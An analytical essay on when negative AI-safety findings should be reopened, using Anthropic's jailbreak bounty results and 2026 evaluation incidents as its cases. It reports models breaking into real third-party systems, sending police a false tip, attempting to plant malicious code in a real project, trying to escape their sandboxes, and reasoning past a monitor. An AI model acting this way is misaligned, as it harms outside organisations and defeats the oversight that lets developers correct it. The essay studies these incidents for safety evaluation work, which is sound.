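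For the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge, nobody got through all eight questions. Over the next two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. In total, 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

The success rebutted any claim that the newer filters had no universal jailbreak, but it did not strictly rebut the bounty's result, which concerned a different version and different questions. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success rule out only rates above about one success per 1,000 hours. If the prototype had the same failure rate as its successor, one in 3,700 hours, the bounty would still have found nothing 44 percent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the bounty's evidence, because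 the hours were not independent trials.

Attackers in the public trial had advantages that criminals would not have. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have repaired them. These conditions made success easier than it would be for a criminal, but they also made the trial better at finding weaknesses.

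The grader sometimes failed too. It refused to mark about 1 percent of submissions, and Anthropic found that running it again would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions. Anthropic re-marked the work of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, because a grading error was most likely to have hidden another success there.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. In the public trial, all 339 participants got past the first question, and only four got past the last. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" was therefore compatible with many harmful answers.

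Anthropic continued its search in May 2025 by moving its bounty hunters to the filters on a new model, Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing bounty meant to assess the safeguards continuously.

### Breaches that nobody had looked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests, and within a day it had found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dated the earliest incident to April. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows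 of a company's production data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

The tests measured whether the models could find secret information hidden in a practice network. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment was used, had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally sent only a sample of transcripts for automated review afterwards.

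Until July, then, Anthropic had no evidence of a breach mostly because it had not looked for one. The discovery showed that the tests had not been sealed, but no thorough search had ever supported the belief that they were sealed. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

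The July review, by contrast, searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the review had left out and that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

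The January incident rebutted the claim that the earliest incidents dated to April. The discovery of the missing transcripts undercut the count of three by showing that it was based on incomplete records, and would have done so even if those transcripts had all been harmless.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful positive control, but a small one, because four successes out of four rule out only detection rates below 47 percent at the usual 5 percent level. The four cases were also alike, since all came from hacking tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search.

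More cases came to light in late September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted real forms and got round restrictions on data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but they called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

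These cases don't contradict the September search if one accepts Anthropic's severity ranking, because the search reported only that there were no others "of similar or worse severity". The broader claim that there were "no other cases" would have been wrong within a month.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The lack of blocked requests in those conversations is therefore no evidence of what they contained. Anthropic could still learn something by searching the conversations, if it kept them.

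After an initial scan of its evaluations, METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that it "currently" had no evidence of any agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. This is a sensible way to state a provisional finding, since Anthropic's first scan had also looked complete for a few weeks before it turned out not to be.

### The July explanation

In July Anthropic had also concluded that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation.

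By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Researchers had replayed the most serious transcript, from Claude Mythos 5, and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

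In July Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped by itself once it had identified its target as real. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, it did so again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the original report was accurate but described an unusual outcome.

Anthropic's longer study left part of the July account unchanged. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned task, and it also concluded that they had not tried to evade oversight. These null results are now based on several methods instead of a quick reading of transcripts, but METR has not yet completed its independent investigation.

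The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The earlier audits may have been accurate about the situations they covered, but they provided almost no evidence about this one.

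One of Anthropic's monitors had a different weakness. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. A lack of flags from that monitor would have been weak evidence that a model that reasoned in this way had behaved safely.

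### Claims that outlive the model tested

A negative finding can also go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag is growing by about four points a year.

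The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when their evaluation took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so neither figure is obviously right for the whole literature.

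A lag does harm mainly when readers don't know which model a finding is about. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2 percent disclose whether this reasoning was turned on.

In one hypothetical example, a 2026 study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without tools, web search or extended reasoning. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and a doctor believes the newspaper. The study may be accurate about GPT-4o mini, and will remain so however good later models become, but the broader claim about AI can become false as models improve.

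News of a better model undercuts that wider conclusion without rebutting it, because the better model may still be bad at diagnosis. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the evaluations, so they do not know how many of the conclusions a current model would overturn.

Stronger elicitation has a similar effect, and several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. In an example from the same paper, a test that gets 90 percent of the possible performance on each of nine settings gets only 39 percent overall if the losses are independent. In practice they are not, because a good setting can make up for a poor one. But sometimes the loss is even larger, as in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. A later test with new scaffolding succeeded with the same model on the same errors, so it did rebut the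 first finding.

### What should reopen a negative conclusion

Each of these cases began with a different kind of new information, and each kind calls for a different response. The team whose model never broke into the practice network could decide in advance how to respond to each.

| New finding | Effect on "the model cannot break in" | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks in, and does so again when the team repeats the attempt | Rebuts it | Withdraw the claim and measure how often it happens |
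| Someone publishes a stronger elicitation method | Undercuts it, more so if the method has helped on similar tasks | Repeat the test with the new method |
| The model gains a tool, or users gain access to its weights | Leaves the old result true of the old set-up only | Test the new set-up |
| The test had a fault | Undercuts every result that depended on the faulty part | Repair it, run a positive control and test again |
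| The model shows signs of recognising the test | Undercuts it if a capable model would have held back | Train the model on the task, or make the test harder to recognise |
| A similar model breaks in | Makes it less probable, depending on the similarity | Test the model with whatever worked on the other one |

The team should repeat a surprising success before withdrawing the old claim, unless the danger is urgent, because the apparent success may be an error. A scoring program may count a failed attempt as a break-in, much as the French navy's recordings seemed to contain a beacon's signal. While the team checks, it can suspend decisions that depend on the old claim.

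Developers' published rules are most specific about faults in tests. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside partners. It resumed them with practices that partners must commit to. Before each evaluation, partners must verify that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. During the evaluation, a monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that crosses them. In its training programme, Anthropic had already required staff to recertify every repaired environment before using it.

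These practices protect future tests but include no rule for withdrawing old results. Someone usually has to read the transcripts to find out which results a fault has affected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that studying what models did during tests helped the institute guard against problems that would have undermined its claims about their capabilities.

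Reviewing safety claims on a fixed timetable can catch changes that nobody noticed at the time. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three to six months is still a long time to leave a claim in place after its evidence has failed, so the company also needs to review its claims when events call them into question.

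Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Notification also helps other developers, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look.

Under proposals for dynamic safety cases, a developer would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions that support it and keep checking them after release. When one of them changed, the developer would have to review every claim that depended on it. This resembles Doyle's program for keeping track of beliefs. The network team might record that "the model cannot break in" depends on a specific model version, a list of tools, an elicitation method and a successful positive control. Adding a tool would then automatically reopen the claim, whether or not anyone was worried.

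The method works only for assumptions that someone has written down and can check. Anthropic's hacking tests depended on the assumption of no internet access. If the company had listed this assumption but relied on its partner's assurance, the safety case would have shown no problem from January to July. A program that checked the connection before each test would have exposed the problem on the first day.

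### How far the doubt should spread

When one negative finding turns out to be wrong, people have to decide whether to keep trusting other negative findings from the same source. Suppose a developer uses a single procedure to test for many dangers, each of which has a 10 percent chance of being present. The procedure never raises a false alarm. It detects 90 percent of the dangers that are present if it is sound but only 30 percent if it is flawed, so a clean result leaves a 1.1 percent chance of danger in the first case and 7.2 percent in the second. After a series of clean results, the developer is 90 percent confident that the procedure is sound, so it puts the chance of each danger at 1.7 percent.

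If one of those dangers turns out to be real, the probability of a flaw rises from 10 to 42 percent, just as the missed leak in Mill Street made a flaw in the engineer's detector more likely. The chance of each of the other dangers roughly doubles, to 3.7 percent. A second reversal would raise that chance to 6.2 percent, and further ones would add little, because the developer would already be almost sure of the flaw.

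The number of findings also matters. If a sound procedure has ruled out 100 dangers, about one of them will be present anyway. A single reversal is therefore no cause for alarm, but seven would be.

The developer can improve on this average by finding out why the procedure failed. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it did not cover the relevant transcripts. That was a good reason to doubt the review's coverage, but not its assessment of the 141,006 runs it examined.

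If a negative finding is overturned for a reason specific to one model, the doubt should stay mostly with findings about that model. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. Mythos 5's behaviour was therefore a poor guide to how often similar models would attack, though it was a good reason to test them.

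If a negative finding was wrong because of a flaw in the test, the results of every model that passed that test should be doubted. This applies to Anthropic's pre-release audits, which lacked an impossible hacking exercise. Anthropic has since built a simulated one, and all eight models it tested took a severely harmful action in some runs, from 12 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The exercise was also simulated, so the models that treated their surroundings as fake were right this time.

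Even within that new set of tests, a model's result on one test doesn't reliably predict its result on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27 percent of runs of the hacking exercise, far less often than Mythos 5. But in a test of whether models would try to break out of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent.

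A third scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight models carried it out. As a positive control, Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. A model that attacked at that rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing ten independent runs without attacking. The absence of attacks is therefore good evidence that the eight models do not share the trained version's tendency to attack, at least in a simplified simulation. It is weaker evidence about a model that would attack only when sure the target was real.
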